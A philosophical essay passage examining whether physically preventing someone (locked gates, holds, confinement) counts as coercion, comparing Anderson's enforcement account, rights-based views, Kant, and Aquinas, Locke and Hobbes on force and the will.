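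On this account, a person can coerce someone without getting what he wants. Kiener reports that most theorists disagree and treat "coerce" as a verb that implies success. Anderson replies that whether a person gives in to a threat may depend only on his mood, which seems a poor basis for deciding what the threatener did. But he allows that an attempt is not coercive if the other person neutralizes the coercer's power. So if the man breaks out of the woman's grip at once and lights the fire, she has probably only tried to coerce him.

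### The argument from credibility

Anderson's main argument is that the pressure account works, even for threats, only because its defenders take for granted the unequal power that his own account describes. A threat puts pressure on a person only if that person has reason to take it seriously, and Anderson asks where that reason comes from. His argument does not depend on how people used the word "coercion" before 1969.

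An account of coercion needs to explain why the victim believes the threat, as well as whether they believe it. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, compares a man who has a real gun with a child who has an obvious water pistol. Both can make a demand, mean it and expect it to work. Nozick can distinguish the two cases because the victims believe only the man, but this doesn't explain why they believe him. A very irrational victim might believe the child. Anderson thinks we should distinguish that case from normal coercion, because it would end if the victim were a little more sensible.

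He develops the point with an example in the 2010 paper. Smith tells Jones to hand over $50, or he will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. On the pressure account, Jones compares losing $50 with losing a valuable car, and pays. Anderson asks what else must be true for the threat to work:

1. Why can't Jones put the car in a garage, or take the sledgehammer away from Smith?
2. What would Smith gain or lose by smashing the car?
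3. Why can't Jones retaliate by doing equal or worse damage to Smith?
4. Why can't Jones rely on the police to deter Smith, or on the courts to make him pay for the damage?

Anderson thinks we could reasonably deny that Smith coerced Jones if Jones could easily and safely have locked the car in his garage but paid anyway. Usually Jones can't protect himself, for example because Smith is stronger and would defeat any attempt.

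It is less obvious why Smith would ever carry out his threat. Once Jones has refused to pay, smashing the car will not get Smith his $50, and it may get him arrested. If he would enjoy smashing it, he has a reason to do so even if Jones pays. So a rational Smith seems to have no reason to carry out the threat, and a rational Jones who realizes this would keep his money.

Threats do work, however, and Anderson attributes this to the threatener's position. A government or a mafia makes threats all the time and needs a reputation for carrying them out. A robber or a bouncer can get what he wants by force if his threat fails, and he threatens first because compliance is easier for him. The 2008 paper adds that a much stronger person can hurt a weaker one with so little trouble to himself that the weaker one would be unwise to test whether the stronger one is being rational.

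The whole argument has four steps:

1. A conditional threat coerces someone only if it is credible.
2. It is credible, in general, only if the threatener could carry it out and the other person could not stop him or make him regret it.
3. So coercive threats draw on a power to block, disable or hurt people.
4. Someone who blocks, disables or hurts a person directly is using the same power without announcing it.

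Anderson concludes that threats are just one way to use this power to coerce, and that the pressure a victim feels is a common side effect.

Anderson is persuasive about what credible threats require, but his conclusion that physical prevention is a central form of coercion needs more support. A promise to pay someone is credible only if the promiser has money or can get it, but handing over money is not a kind of promising. Similarly, the power to lock a man up may make a threat to do so credible without making locking him up a kind of coercion. Anderson has to show that this power is what matters about coercion, not only that coercers need it.

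Anderson tries to show this by comparing threats with lies. Suppose the woman falsely warns the arsonist that armed guards are hiding behind the house. He might be just as frightened as if she had aimed a gun at him. But he could check the warning, and if he found it was a lie, it would no longer deter him. More information would not help him against the gun. A teacher who penalizes late homework also puts pressure on people by announcing a bad consequence, but we don't ordinarily think she needs a special justification. Anderson explains these differences by arguing that the coercer, unlike the liar or the teacher, has the power to stop a person whatever his reasons for acting. Since people who use direct force have the same power, this is a better reason for treating the gun and the cell together than the argument about credibility is on its own.

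### Coercers who seem to lack power

Some coercers do not seem to have superior power. The woman who stops the man with an empty gun, for instance, could not have shot him. Anderson replies that bluffers are a kind of free rider, because they rely on power that other people have demonstrated. The man gives in because people with guns often do shoot, and if most guns turned out to be empty, victims would stop giving in.

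The reply explains why bluffs work, but it slightly weakens the account, because the power behind a threat no longer has to belong to the person who makes it. Someone who uses direct force must have that power herself. The woman can frighten the man with an empty gun, but a gate that doesn't lock will keep him out only if he assumes it does and never tries it.

*The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett 2024) describes another difficult case, in which a mugger robs a mayor at gunpoint. Lovett raises it as an apparent difficulty for an egalitarian theory of what is objectionable about coercion, but it also tests Anderson's account of what coercion is. The mayor is far more powerful than the mugger in most respects, and the gun only briefly makes up some of the difference. Anderson can answer that the relevant power is the power each can use against the other in the circumstances. The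 mayor cannot call on the city's police while the mugger is pointing the gun, and the mugger can take the wallet by force if the mayor refuses. This answer seems right, but it means that one person can have superior power over another even if the advantage lasts only a minute or two.

Kidnapping is harder for Anderson to explain. A kidnapper has power over the child he is holding but not over her parents, from whom he demands a ransom. Anderson suggests that the parents may be acting on the child's behalf, so that the kidnapper coerces her, or that their duty to protect her makes it necessary for them to pay. Neither explanation covers someone who pays only out of affection. Anderson accepts this and gives the example of a rabbit called Toby, whose owners threatened online to cook him unless people who objected paid $50,000. Anderson denies that the owners coerced anyone who paid. That is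 plausible for people who paid to save Toby, but less so for a man who sells his house to ransom a friend when he has no duty to go that far.

### Force and threats in police work

Anderson also argues from how police and prisons operate. In his encyclopedia entry, he notes that officers tell a person in custody to move or stay still, and shackle and manhandle him if he refuses. The orders and the physical force are two ways of enforcing the same decision about where he will be. Prisons combine force and threats in the same way.

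It doesn't follow that force and threats are the same kind of thing. A police officer may also ask politely before threatening anyone, and the request serves the same purpose, but nobody would call it coercion. Anderson could answer that the request works only if the person is willing to cooperate, while shackles work even if he isn't. This is Lucas's idea again, and the argument from practice depends on it. Threats fit the idea less well, because a stubborn enough person can ignore them. They fit it best when the threatener can use force if the threat fails.

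The state's claim to a monopoly on coercion provides a more independent argument. According to Anderson, a state must protect people from private coercion to have authority over them. A state that suppressed private threats but let citizens lock their enemies in private dungeons would not be providing that protection. Political philosophers who discuss the monopoly therefore need a term that covers physical confinement as well as threats, and "coercion" is the one they have traditionally used.

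### Calling both coercion but keeping them apart

Michael Bayles (1972) and Grant Lamond (1996, 2000) take a middle position. They count direct force as a means of coercion but analyse it separately from coercion by threat. In Bayles's terms, the woman who locks the man in a cell uses occurrent coercion, and the woman who aims a gun at him uses dispositional coercion.

Lamond's analysis of threats gives one reason for the separation. According to Anderson's 2008 paper, Lamond holds that a threat has three features: the proposed consequence is unwelcome to the person threatened, the threatener proposes it for that reason, and he commits himself to bringing it about if the person doesn't comply. Lamond thinks threats need justifying because they are proposals "deliberately to impose a disadvantage on another".

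The woman with the gun fits this description, since she threatens to shoot the man because he does not want to be shot. But when she locks the gate, his dislike of it is no part of her plan, because the gate will keep him out however he feels. If Lamond is right about threats, any direct force that needs justifying must need it for some other reason.

Against Lamond's account of threats, Anderson argues that people often set out to disadvantage each other without needing any special justification, as when a host seats a social rival between two bores at dinner. He also doubts that a threatener has to commit himself to anything, since a bluffer does not, and a very powerful person may make a threat before deciding what he will do if the other person refuses. These are good objections, but they do not affect the claim that force and threats are different kinds of coercion.

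His general complaint about the middle position is that its defenders say almost nothing about force after accepting it as a form of coercion. They treat coercion by threat as having little or no relation to coercion by force, which makes it hard to see why both should be called coercion. Bayles and Lamond could adopt Lucas's answer, that both are ways of getting a decision carried out against resistance, and still keep their distinction. Their position has the same practical advantage as Anderson's for someone writing a rule, because a rule against coercion would cover the man chained to the cellar wall.

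### The objection about responsibility

A lifeguard who stays on the sand because he is afraid has a different excuse from a lifeguard someone has tied to his chair. McCloskey and others exclude force from coercion partly to distinguish such cases, and they could object that Anderson conflates them.

Anderson agrees with Alan Wertheimer, who made an extensive study of coercion in American law, that the effect of coercion on responsibility varies with the context and that judging it may require moral assumptions. The enforcement account alone therefore cannot settle how coercion affects responsibility. But he thinks cases of direct force are often easy to judge. Nobody can have a duty to do what he is unable to do, so the tied lifeguard has an excuse unless he is to blame for being tied up. Similarly, a father who says he neglected his children because he was in prison has to explain how he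 came to be there.

Anderson also describes a threat that excuses a person in much the same way as force does. A bouncer who can carry a customer out of a bar tells her he will do it unless she leaves, and she walks out. Anderson thinks we may regard her walking out as no more voluntary than being carried, because she would have ended up on the pavement whatever she decided. The lifeguard could be in the same position. If a much stronger man says, "Stay in that chair or I'll tie you to it," and the lifeguard cannot get past him, the lifeguard has as good an excuse for staying as if he were already tied up. He would have a very poor excuse if the man threatened only to break his sunglasses.

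So people can class force and threats together and still distinguish between excuses. Doing so would cause confusion only if they judged whether someone was to blame solely by whether he had been coerced. That would be a mistake even if coercion included only threats, since the threat in Kiener's example, to break a window, would not excuse a killing.

Anderson adds a reason for excusing victims of private coercion in particular. The state forbids them to build up private force and promises to protect them instead. When it fails to protect them, he argues, it would be unjust to hold them accountable for giving in. This reason applies both to a gunman's victim and to a prisoner in a private dungeon.

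### The objection that the dispute is only verbal

Both sides agree that when the woman locks the gate, the man wants to burn the house, cannot reach it, and has not chosen to leave it alone. They may therefore seem to disagree only about whether to use the word "coercion".

Anderson raises this possibility himself, admitting that the two accounts agree about many central cases and that the choice between them may depend on what a person is trying to find out. But he says that they disagree about whether coercion is important because of the pressure on the coercee or the coercer's power, and that this leads to different conclusions about cases without direct force, such as homework penalties, the opium laws and the threat to Toby. In *The forces of law* (2016), the legal philosopher Leslie Green also rejects the idea that people can settle the meaning by decree, writing that what counts as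 coercion "is not a matter for generalization or stipulation". The disagreement has continued since Anderson's paper. Woodbury-Smith (2020) defends an account of coercion as forced choice and denies that physically manipulating a person is coercion.

Anderson's reply shows that the two accounts differ in substance, but some disagreements between them may still be only verbal. If two people agree that chaining a man to a wall requires a justification, and agree about when it is justified, they may disagree only about whether to call it coercion. The word matters when a general principle uses it. For example, the principle that nobody may coerce another person without a justification covers chaining the man only if direct force can count as coercion.

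## The view that it depends on what the person had a right to do

When the woman seizes the arsonist's arms, she takes nothing from him that he was entitled to keep, because nobody has a right to burn down a house with a family in it. On the rights-based account, she has therefore not coerced him, because coercing a person means violating his rights or threatening to. On Immanuel Kant's view, she has coerced him but was entitled to, because rights determine only when coercion is justified, not what counts as coercion. She acted well on both views, but only on Kant's did she do something that needed a justification.

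### Nozick's slave and the two baselines

The rights-based account grew out of an ambiguity in Nozick's baseline for threats, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Anderson points out in his encyclopedia entry that each of these words can describe either what usually happens or what ought to happen. For example, a teacher whose pupils are always late may expect them to be late again, while still expecting them to be on time in the sense that they ought to be.

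Nozick invented a case in which the two baselines give different results. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day he says that he won't beat him the next morning if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. On the expected baseline, the slave will be beaten anyway, so refusing would leave him no worse off and the owner has made him an offer. On the moral baseline, nobody may beat him or, Kiener adds, keep him as a slave. Compared with that, refusing would leave him much worse off, so the owner has threatened him. If the slave complies to escape the beating, the owner clearly seems to have coerced him, and only the moral baseline gives that result.

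Nozick used the expected baseline in another case, in which a drug dealer tells an addict who regularly buys from him that he will supply him today only if the addict beats somebody up. Nobody ought to be selling the addict drugs, so going without would not leave him worse off than he should be. But it would leave him worse off than he expected to be, and Nozick thought that the dealer was threatening him. Nozick therefore proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one that the recipient prefers, which is the moral baseline for the slave and the expected one for the addict.

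Nozick's rule counts against the claim that the arsonist was not coerced. People are not usually shot, but he ought to be if that is the only way to save the family. The two baselines therefore differ, and he prefers the one on which nobody shoots him. So under the rule, the woman with the gun is threatening him, whatever he had a right to do.

Gorr asked why a person's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed that they should always determine the baseline. Anderson's entry uses the example of an electric company to show that coercion would then be nearly everywhere. Customers would prefer free electricity, so by that baseline a company that warns them to pay their bills is threatening them.

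### Wertheimer's test

Alan Wertheimer avoided the problem in his book *Coercion* (1987) by relying on the moral baseline throughout. Anderson's entry describes his test for a coercive threat as having two parts, and a proposal has to pass both:

1. The proposer indicates that if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be. Usually this means that he will violate her rights.
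2. The proposal leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. This too is a moral judgement, and it depends on what he is demanding.

The threat to break a man's window unless he kills someone fails the second part, because he is not entitled to give in. Kiener's example, a threat to cut off a man's arm unless he damages a car, passes both parts.

The first part of the test distinguishes between proposals that put similar pressure on people. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" may frighten an employee no more than one who says "Do your job or I will fire you." Kiener reports that defenders of moralized accounts think only the first employer coerces her, because only his proposal is illegitimate.

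Wertheimer developed the test by studying how American courts treat contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches and medical procedures. The rights-based account is most convincing in such cases, where a judge has to decide whether to hold someone to what she agreed to. Almost everyone who signs a contract is under some pressure, and a court that released all of them would enforce very few contracts, so it makes sense for a judge to ask whether the other party was entitled to apply the pressure.

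The first part of the test decides the case of the woman with the gun. If nothing less than shooting the man will save the family, shooting him would not violate his rights, so she is not threatening to make him worse off than he ought to be. She has therefore not coerced him, even though he had no reasonable choice but to drop the matches.

### Extending the test to force

Moralized accounts mostly deal with threats and offers, as Kiener notes, so the test must be adjusted to cover a locked gate. The obvious change is to replace "threatens to violate a right" with "violates a right". Then the captor who chains a sleeping man to a cellar wall coerces him, because the man had a right to get up and leave, but the woman who holds the arsonist's arms doesn't coerce him, because he had no right to go on.

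These verdicts are attractive because only the rights-based account classifies the captor, but not the woman, as a coercer. Under Nozick's conditions the captor does not coerce, and the enforcement account treats the two alike.

The second part of the test is harder to extend. It was meant to exclude threats that are wrongful but trivial, but a person who is physically stopped has no choice, however little is at stake. Suppose a stranger on a station platform holds a commuter's sleeve for two seconds, and she misses her train. He had no right to hold her and she could not get free in time, but it would be odd to say that he coerced her. An account of coercion by force needs some other way to exclude trivial cases, such as a minimum duration or degree of harm.

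A person who has no right to do something may still have a right not to be stopped in a particular way. A man has no right to break his promise to visit his aunt, but she may not lock him in her sitting room to make him keep it. The arsonist has no complaint about the gate, but if the gate would have been enough to stop him, he may have had a right not to be drugged. If the danger is over by the second day of his week in the cell, he may have a right to leave.

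If the arsonist "had no right to go on", somebody could permissibly stop him, but some ways of stopping him might still violate his rights. A rights-based theorist therefore also needs an account of necessary and proportionate force before she can say which of the woman's five methods coerce him.

### Defending oneself against rape

In *The Normative Concept of Coercion* (1980), Cheyney Ryan argued for tying coercion to wrongdoing. He considered someone who threatens to kill an assailant to defend herself or a loved one against rape. As Anderson reports the argument, Ryan thought it absurd to say that she had coerced the assailant into stopping. If a death threat does not coerce him, it would be strange if pushing him away or bolting a door did.

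Anderson denies that this is absurd. He thinks she coerced the man and was justified in doing so, as the law ordinarily recognizes. The technique is the same whether or not its use is justified. He adds that if someone used it for a less important purpose, such as keeping a person from pushing into a queue, few people would object to calling it coercion, even though pushing in is also wrong.

The queue example does not help Anderson much. A person who pushes into a queue still has a right not to be threatened with death for it, so Ryan could agree that this threat is coercive. To test Ryan's view, we would need a threat that fits the offence, such as "Go back to your place or we'll move you there." People who think that those in the queue would be coercing the man, while acting entirely within their rights, should side with Anderson. I don't expect everyone to think so.

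Anderson could give a better reply, that "she coerced him" sounds like an accusation, and nobody wants to accuse a woman for fighting off a rapist. But if someone asked how she got the man to stop, it would be natural to answer that she forced him to at gunpoint. "She coerced him" may sound absurd because it seems to blame her, not because it misdescribes what she did.

William Edmundson describes a "98-pound weakling" who builds up his muscles until the local bully no longer wants to pick on him, and says that the weakling has not coerced the bully. Anderson agrees, but his explanation doesn't depend on the bully's having no right to hit people, even though the case seems at first to favour putting rights into the definition. He distinguishes using power to block attacks from using it, or threatening to use it, to disable the attacker more broadly. The two differ in what a person aims at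 and what techniques he is prepared to use. This is why the woman's gate is a less clear case for him than her hold or her sedative.

### Rothbard and the invasion of person or property

The economist Murray Rothbard gave a libertarian version of the rights-based account in *For a New Liberty* (1973). He restricted coercion to invasions of a person or his property by force or the threat of it, so he judged a use of force by who started it. The captor invades the sleeping man's person when he puts the chain on. The woman who seizes the arsonist's arms is repelling an invasion, so she does not coerce him.

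Since force is central to this definition, Rothbard can easily count the chain as coercive. But he also needs to know who owns what. The neighbour owns the gate and the land behind it, so a man it keeps out has lost nothing of his own. If the woman padlocks the arsonist's front door while he is inside packing his matches, she interferes with his house and his movements. She then has to argue that his attack has already begun, although he has not left home.

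Appealing to ownership avoids an implausible conclusion. The legal economist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that private property is itself a system of coercion, because an owner can exclude other people and the state will back him with force. Hale did not mean this as a condemnation. But by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to let someone touch her is coercing him, since the law will also back her refusal with force. Hardly anyone would accept that description, and Rothbard can reject it because nobody else has a right to her body.

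The disadvantage appears when people disagree about ownership. Suppose two families claim the same field, and each puts up a fence to keep the other out. Each says that it is repelling an invasion and that the other family is using coercion. We can't use Rothbard's definition to decide which of them is right until we know who owns the field. A defender of one family's title also can't argue that the title is good because it leaves everyone uncoerced, since he had to assume the title to reach that conclusion.

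### Circularity and justified coercion

The same problem arises whenever somebody uses coercion to explain why an act is wrong. A natural explanation of why the captor may not chain the man to the wall is that this would be coercing him. But a rights-based theorist says that the chaining is coercion, and the woman's hold is not, because chaining the man wrongs him, which makes the explanation circular.

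Rights-based theorists can avoid circularity by describing the relevant rights without mentioning coercion. For example, people have a right to move about freely. A captor who chains a man violates this right and so coerces him. If the man signs a contract to get the chain removed, the contract does not bind him. The violation of his right already explains why the chaining was wrong, so coercion is needed only to explain why the contract is invalid.

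This answer works, but it is open to the charge of redundancy that Kiener also reports. Once we know that the captor violated the man's right to move about, we learn nothing more about whether the captor acted wrongly from being told that he also coerced the man. A court deciding about the contract can accept this, but it is a bigger problem for someone who hoped that knowing whether the woman would be coercing the arsonist might help settle whether she may stop him.

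In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson argues that we must sometimes recognize coercion before we can decide whether anyone has done wrong, which reverses the order that rights-based theorists assume. He imagines a private association that enforces its wishes with threats, as a state does, for purposes at least as good as the state's. Most people think that the state may suppress it, and the reason seems to be that the association is using coercion. A rights-based theorist might answer that private enforcers are more likely to make mistakes and harder to hold to account. But those are worries about letting private people use a particular technique, and the theorist still needs a word for that technique.

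In the same paper Anderson takes the robber and the policeman who threatens to shoot him unless he stops, and considers three things that one might say about the policeman:

- His threat is coercive because it is wrong to some degree, though perhaps justified overall.
- His threat is not wrong, so it is not coercive.
- His threat is coercive, and whether it is wrong is a separate question.

Anderson rejects the suggestion that the policeman's action against the robber is slightly wrong, because we do not usually think this about threats made in genuine defence of others. He also rejects the claim that the action is not coercive, because people have long regarded states as users of coercion. He therefore accepts that the policeman coerces the robber without doing wrong.

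Edmundson accepts that the policeman's threat isn't coercive. He argues that if a state is justified in punishing wrongdoers, then in threatening to punish them it does not propose to make them worse off than they ought to be. On a moralized account, it follows that a state does not coerce anyone by enforcing just laws. This view is consistent, but it makes "justified coercion" nearly a contradiction.

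Other theorists, including Wertheimer and Lamond, want to keep the phrase. One way to do so is to use a weaker standard that Kiener describes, which counts a proposal as illegitimate if carrying it out would normally wrong a person, even if it would not in this case. If this standard also applies to force, the woman coerces the arsonist, because seizing people's arms normally wrongs them. She can then cite the family's safety as her justification.

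But the weaker standard gives up the result that made the account attractive to Ryan. If an act can be coercive because it is normally wrong, then threatening a man with death is coercive even when he is a rapist and his victim makes the threat. A theorist cannot say both that the victim did not coerce him and that coercion is sometimes justified because acts of that kind sometimes violate no one's rights.

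Much of the dispute is about whether "coerce" is like "murder", which applies only to wrongful acts, or like "kill", which applies whether or not the act is wrong. Anderson's entry offers a practical reason for treating it like "kill". A state's rulers can use the same police and cells to stop murderers or to drive out an unpopular minority, so we have reason to keep watch on this power before we know how they will use it.

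### Kant's hindrance to a hindrance

Kant's argument lets us say that the woman coerces the arsonist and does so rightfully. It comes from the "Doctrine of Right", the part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with law, and it has five steps:

1. An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, meaning a law that applies equally to all.
2. An action that cannot do so is wrong, and it hinders freedom.
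3. Coercion also hinders freedom.
4. But resisting something that hinders an effect helps to bring the effect about.
5. So coercion that resists a wrong is a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom. It is consistent with everyone's freedom and therefore right.

Burning the house is incompatible with the family's freedom under any law that applies equally to them and to the arsonist. By locking the gate, the woman hinders him from hindering them. Anderson's entry quotes Kant's conclusion that "Right and authorization to use coercion therefore mean one and the same thing".

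Arthur Ripstein, in *Force and Freedom* (2009), reads Kant as saying that freedom is independence, which means not being subject to another person's choice. On this reading, freedom isn't a quantity of options that we can add up, and each person is entitled to as much independence as is consistent with the same independence for everyone else. If the argument instead weighed the little freedom the woman takes from the man against the larger amount she saves for the family, it would justify too much. One could also protect many people's freedom by locking up an innocent man whom a mob wanted out of the way. On Ripstein's reading, the innocent man has not stepped beyond his share, so the mob's demands give nobody a reason to confine him.

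Ripstein illustrates wrongs of this kind with a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You may never find out, but he has still wronged you by using your house for his purposes without your permission. If you had come home early and locked him out, you would have hindered a hindrance to your freedom without preventing any harm.

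This reading also shows why coercion, for Kant, need not involve a threat. The napper subjects you to his choice without saying anything, and your locked door likewise defeats his choice without a threat. The gate, the hold and the cell can therefore all be coercive for Kant.

But independence raises a question about the third step. If the arsonist's freedom never included burning houses, it is hard to see how the locked gate hinders it. Kant seems to need two senses of freedom. The gate counts as coercion because it reduces what the man can choose to do, but this coercion is consistent with freedom because it doesn't reduce the independence he has a right to. Without the first sense, Kant would reach the same conclusion as Edmundson, and there would be no coercion to justify.

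Kant's formula doesn't specify what people are entitled to do, so we also need to know that before we can apply the argument to a particular case. Suppose a farmer locks a gate to keep a walker off his hill. In Scotland, where the public has a legal right to walk across most open land, he may be hindering her freedom. In a country without such a right, she may be hindering his freedom, and he is hindering that hindrance.

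Kant recognized part of this problem. He thought that where there is no state, people may have rights but hold them only provisionally, because in a dispute there is no judge "competent to render a verdict having rightful force". Public law would settle the dispute between the farmer and the walker, but it cannot settle every case. The laws of a slave-owning society entitle an owner to chain a runaway, and by those laws the chain prevents a wrong. To reject that conclusion, we have to say that such laws are incompatible with equal freedom, which requires an account of freedom that does not come from the laws.

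So Kant depends on a theory of rights as much as Rothbard does, but at a later stage. The farmer and the walker can agree that the locked gate is stopping her, and that the farmer therefore owes her a justification, while disagreeing about whether he has one. On Rothbard's definition, that disagreement would also keep them from agreeing on whether he was coercing her.

### The wrong man

Suppose the woman has heard that an arsonist is on his way. Late at night she sees a man walking towards her neighbour's house with a can of petrol and matches. She runs over and pins his arms. After two minutes the neighbour shouts from a window that the man is his brother, who has brought fuel for the generator. The table compares this hold with the one she would have used on the real arsonist.

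| View | The arsonist | The brother |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure account | She does not coerce him. | She does not coerce him. |
| Enforcement account | She coerces him. | She coerces him. |
| Rights-based account, strict version | She does not coerce him. | She coerces him. |
| Kant | She coerces him, rightfully. | She coerces him, and has no right to. |

The strict rights-based account is the only one of the four on which she coerces one man but not the other, even though her grip, strength and intention are the same in both cases. On this account, she has no way of knowing that she is coercing him. People can violate rights by mistake, which makes this result less strange. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella, for example, has taken another person's property even if he was sure it was his own.

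A stranger consequence of the strict account is that a passer-by could watch the whole struggle and be unable to tell whether the woman was coercing the man until the neighbour opened the window. But Anderson observes in the entry that an action can be obviously coercive even when it is difficult or impossible to find out whether it is right. That would seem to be true for someone who saw her pinning the man to the ground.

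A rights-based theorist might reply that rights depend on the evidence. On this view, since the woman had good reason to think the brother was the arsonist, he had no right at that moment to be let go, so she did not coerce him. This makes her oath easier to keep, but it is unfair to the brother, who was carrying petrol to a generator and did nothing to lose his rights. If he had no rights against her, he had no grounds to complain about lying in the mud and no right to throw her off.

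The opposite mistake is also a problem for this view. Suppose the woman grabs a stranger out of spite, and he turns out to have been on his way to burn the house. If only his plans matter, she has not coerced him, although she meant to and did not know she was protecting anyone. To avoid this, the theorist could require the person who uses force to know why it is permissible, but the definition of coercion would then depend on her reasons as well as his rights.

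The brother's case is simpler on Kant's view. The woman coerced him, and her coercion had no justification because he was not hindering anybody's freedom. Her mistake may excuse her from blame, but it doesn't make the hold rightful. The brother could push her away, because he would be hindering a hindrance to freedom. Kant's point about the missing judge also applies, since she decided the man's guilt by herself in the dark. A police officer might have made the same mistake, but the brother could then have taken his complaint to a court whose authority both were bound to accept.

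The two views also give the woman different reasons to be careful. For Kant, she is about to coerce the man whether or not he is the arsonist, so she needs to be right about who he is. If she accepts the strict rights-based account, she believes she will be coercing him only if he is innocent, so doubts about his identity give her a similar reason to be careful. But if she feels certain that he is the arsonist, she will think she is not coercing anyone, and her objection to coercion will give her no reason to check who he is.

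## Whether prevention overrides the will or only frustrates it

People who object to physical prevention often say that it overrides a person's will. People who defend it reply that a locked gate does nothing to anyone's will, since the man outside still wants to burn the house. Both can be right, because "overriding someone's will" can mean any of three things:

- *Frustrating* it: he still wills the act but cannot carry it out.
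- *Bending* it: he chooses differently because someone has put pressure on him.
- *Replacing* it: someone else moves his body, or changes what he wants.

The woman frustrates the arsonist's will by locking the gate, and bends it by aiming a gun at him. If she gave him a drug that took away his wish to burn things, she would be replacing his will.

### Aquinas on what force cannot reach

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked in the *Summa Theologiae* whether anyone can do violence to the will. In his answer, which appears in English as New Advent's *The voluntary and the involuntary*, he distinguishes the act of willing from acts that the will commands and another power of the person carries out, such as walking or speaking. Force can prevent a man from walking by stopping his limbs from carrying out the command, but it cannot force him to will anything.

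Aquinas argues that an act of will is an inclination that comes from inside a person, from his knowledge of what he is after, whereas violence comes from outside. An act of will therefore cannot be forced, because it would have to come from both inside and outside the person. He compares the will to a stone, which someone can throw upwards but cannot cause to rise by its own natural inclination. Similarly, someone can drag a man along, but that movement cannot come from the man's own will.

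This shows only that nothing could count as forcing an act of will, given what Aquinas means by "force" and "will". It doesn't rule out changing a person's will from outside. Aquinas thinks God can do this, though not by compulsion. He also accepts that heat, cold and other physical influences can change the body in ways that rouse desires, but he does not think this makes the resulting acts less voluntary.

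Aquinas holds that when force moves or stops a person's body, it "effects something against the will", and what happens is involuntary. Fear has a weaker effect. He calls it voluntary when sailors throw their cargo overboard in a storm, because at that moment they want it gone. Their act is involuntary only in the sense that they would not have wanted to do it in calm weather. He explains that a frightened person's will does something, while the will of a person under compulsion "does nothing inwardly".

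McCloskey argued that force is not coercion because a forced person does not act. Aquinas used the same fact to explain why force is the clear case of involuntariness and fear a mixed one. So if overriding someone's will means bringing things about without any cooperation from it, the woman overrides the arsonist's will more completely by holding him than by threatening him with her gun.

Aquinas adds that a person does not suffer violence while he is willing to undergo what is done to him, even if he does nothing himself. Suppose the arsonist is frightened of his own temper and asks a friend to hold his arms until it passes. While he stands still, the friend is doing what he wants. If he loses his temper and struggles, the friend frustrates his present will in order to carry out his earlier one.

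### Locke's locked room

In "Of Power", a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke distinguishes two ways of acting against a person's will. He calls it compulsion when a person's action begins or continues contrary to the preference of his mind, and restraint when something hinders or stops an action contrary to his volition. The policeman who presses a suspect's thumb to a scanner compels him, while the woman restrains the arsonist with her gate or her grip.

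Locke thought that a person can do something voluntarily without being free to do otherwise. Suppose someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks them both in. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. Locke says that he stays voluntarily, although he is not at liberty to leave. Locke defines liberty as a person's power to do or not do a thing as he chooses, and thinks that asking whether the will itself is free makes no more sense than asking whether sleep is swift or virtue square.

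If the arsonist changes his mind and turns back before he reaches the gate, he is like the man in the locked room. He leaves the house alone voluntarily, although he could not have burned it. The woman has taken away his power to burn it, but she hasn't frustrated his will or, in Locke's sense, restrained him, because he never tried to do what she had made impossible.

The case of someone who knows that he has no alternative is less clear. Locke claims that a paralysed man sits still voluntarily as long as he would rather sit than move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* discusses the commentator Stuart's worry that a man who knows he cannot move cannot willingly refrain from moving. The worry may arise because the paralysis would have kept him still anyway. The notes answer that his volition can still also be a cause of his stillness. But this doesn't explain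 how he can decide against something he knows to be impossible.

Locke himself gives a reason to take this problem seriously. He observes that a man might prefer flying to walking, but nobody would say he wills to fly, because willing involves using control one believes one has. After five minutes of pulling at the latch, the arsonist believes he cannot get in. He may still wish the house would burn, but on Locke's definition he no longer wills to burn it.

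The gate has changed his will, because he has given up an intention. This differs from bending his will, because the woman has not made burning the house worse for him. He gave up because he saw that he could not do it, as he would have if a flood had cut off the road. The claim that prevention leaves the will untouched is therefore true only while he is still trying, or if a person's "will" includes his wishes.

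### Hobbes on fear and walls

Thomas Hobbes holds that physical obstacles take away liberty but fear does not. In "Of the Liberty of Subjects", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651, Standard Ebooks edition), he defines liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Water behind a bank and a man in chains both lack it. But a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear of sinking does so "very willingly", since he could refuse. Someone who pays a debt only because he fears prison also acts at liberty, because nobody stopped him from keeping the money. Hobbes calls laws "artificial chains" that hold people because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult.

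On Hobbes's account of liberty, the arsonist is free to light the fire when the woman points a gun at him, but not when she has locked the gate. Anyone who objects to threats because they reduce liberty in this sense should therefore object to the gate instead.

Hobbes uses this difference to decide when a prisoner is bound to obey his conqueror. If the conqueror spares the prisoner's life and leaves him physically free on condition that he becomes a subject, and the prisoner accepts, the agreement binds him even though he had no other way to save himself. But a prisoner kept in chains has not bound himself to anything and may escape by any means he can. Few people now think that promises made at swordpoint are binding, but we can reject that part of Hobbes's view and still accept that only the frightened prisoner made a promise that needs assessing.

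Hobbes's definition of liberty has an odd consequence for sedation. He says that when the obstacle to a thing's motion is in the thing itself, it lacks power, not liberty, as when sickness keeps a man in bed. The sedated arsonist seems to be in the same condition. If so, the woman who sedated him has taken away his power to burn the house but not his liberty. Hobbes was probably thinking of illnesses that nobody had caused, but his definition depends on where the obstacle is, not on who put it there.

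### Frustrated, bent or replaced

The university handout *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026) summarizes Joel Feinberg's scale of ways to get people to act, from most to least forceful. Compulsion, the most forceful, makes the alternatives impossible, as a locked door or an irresistible grip does. Next comes what he calls compulsive pressure, when resistance is possible but very hard. Coercion by threat is less forceful still, because it leaves the alternatives possible but makes their consequences too bad to accept, and so, in Feinberg's phrase, it "forces (without necessitating) a choice".

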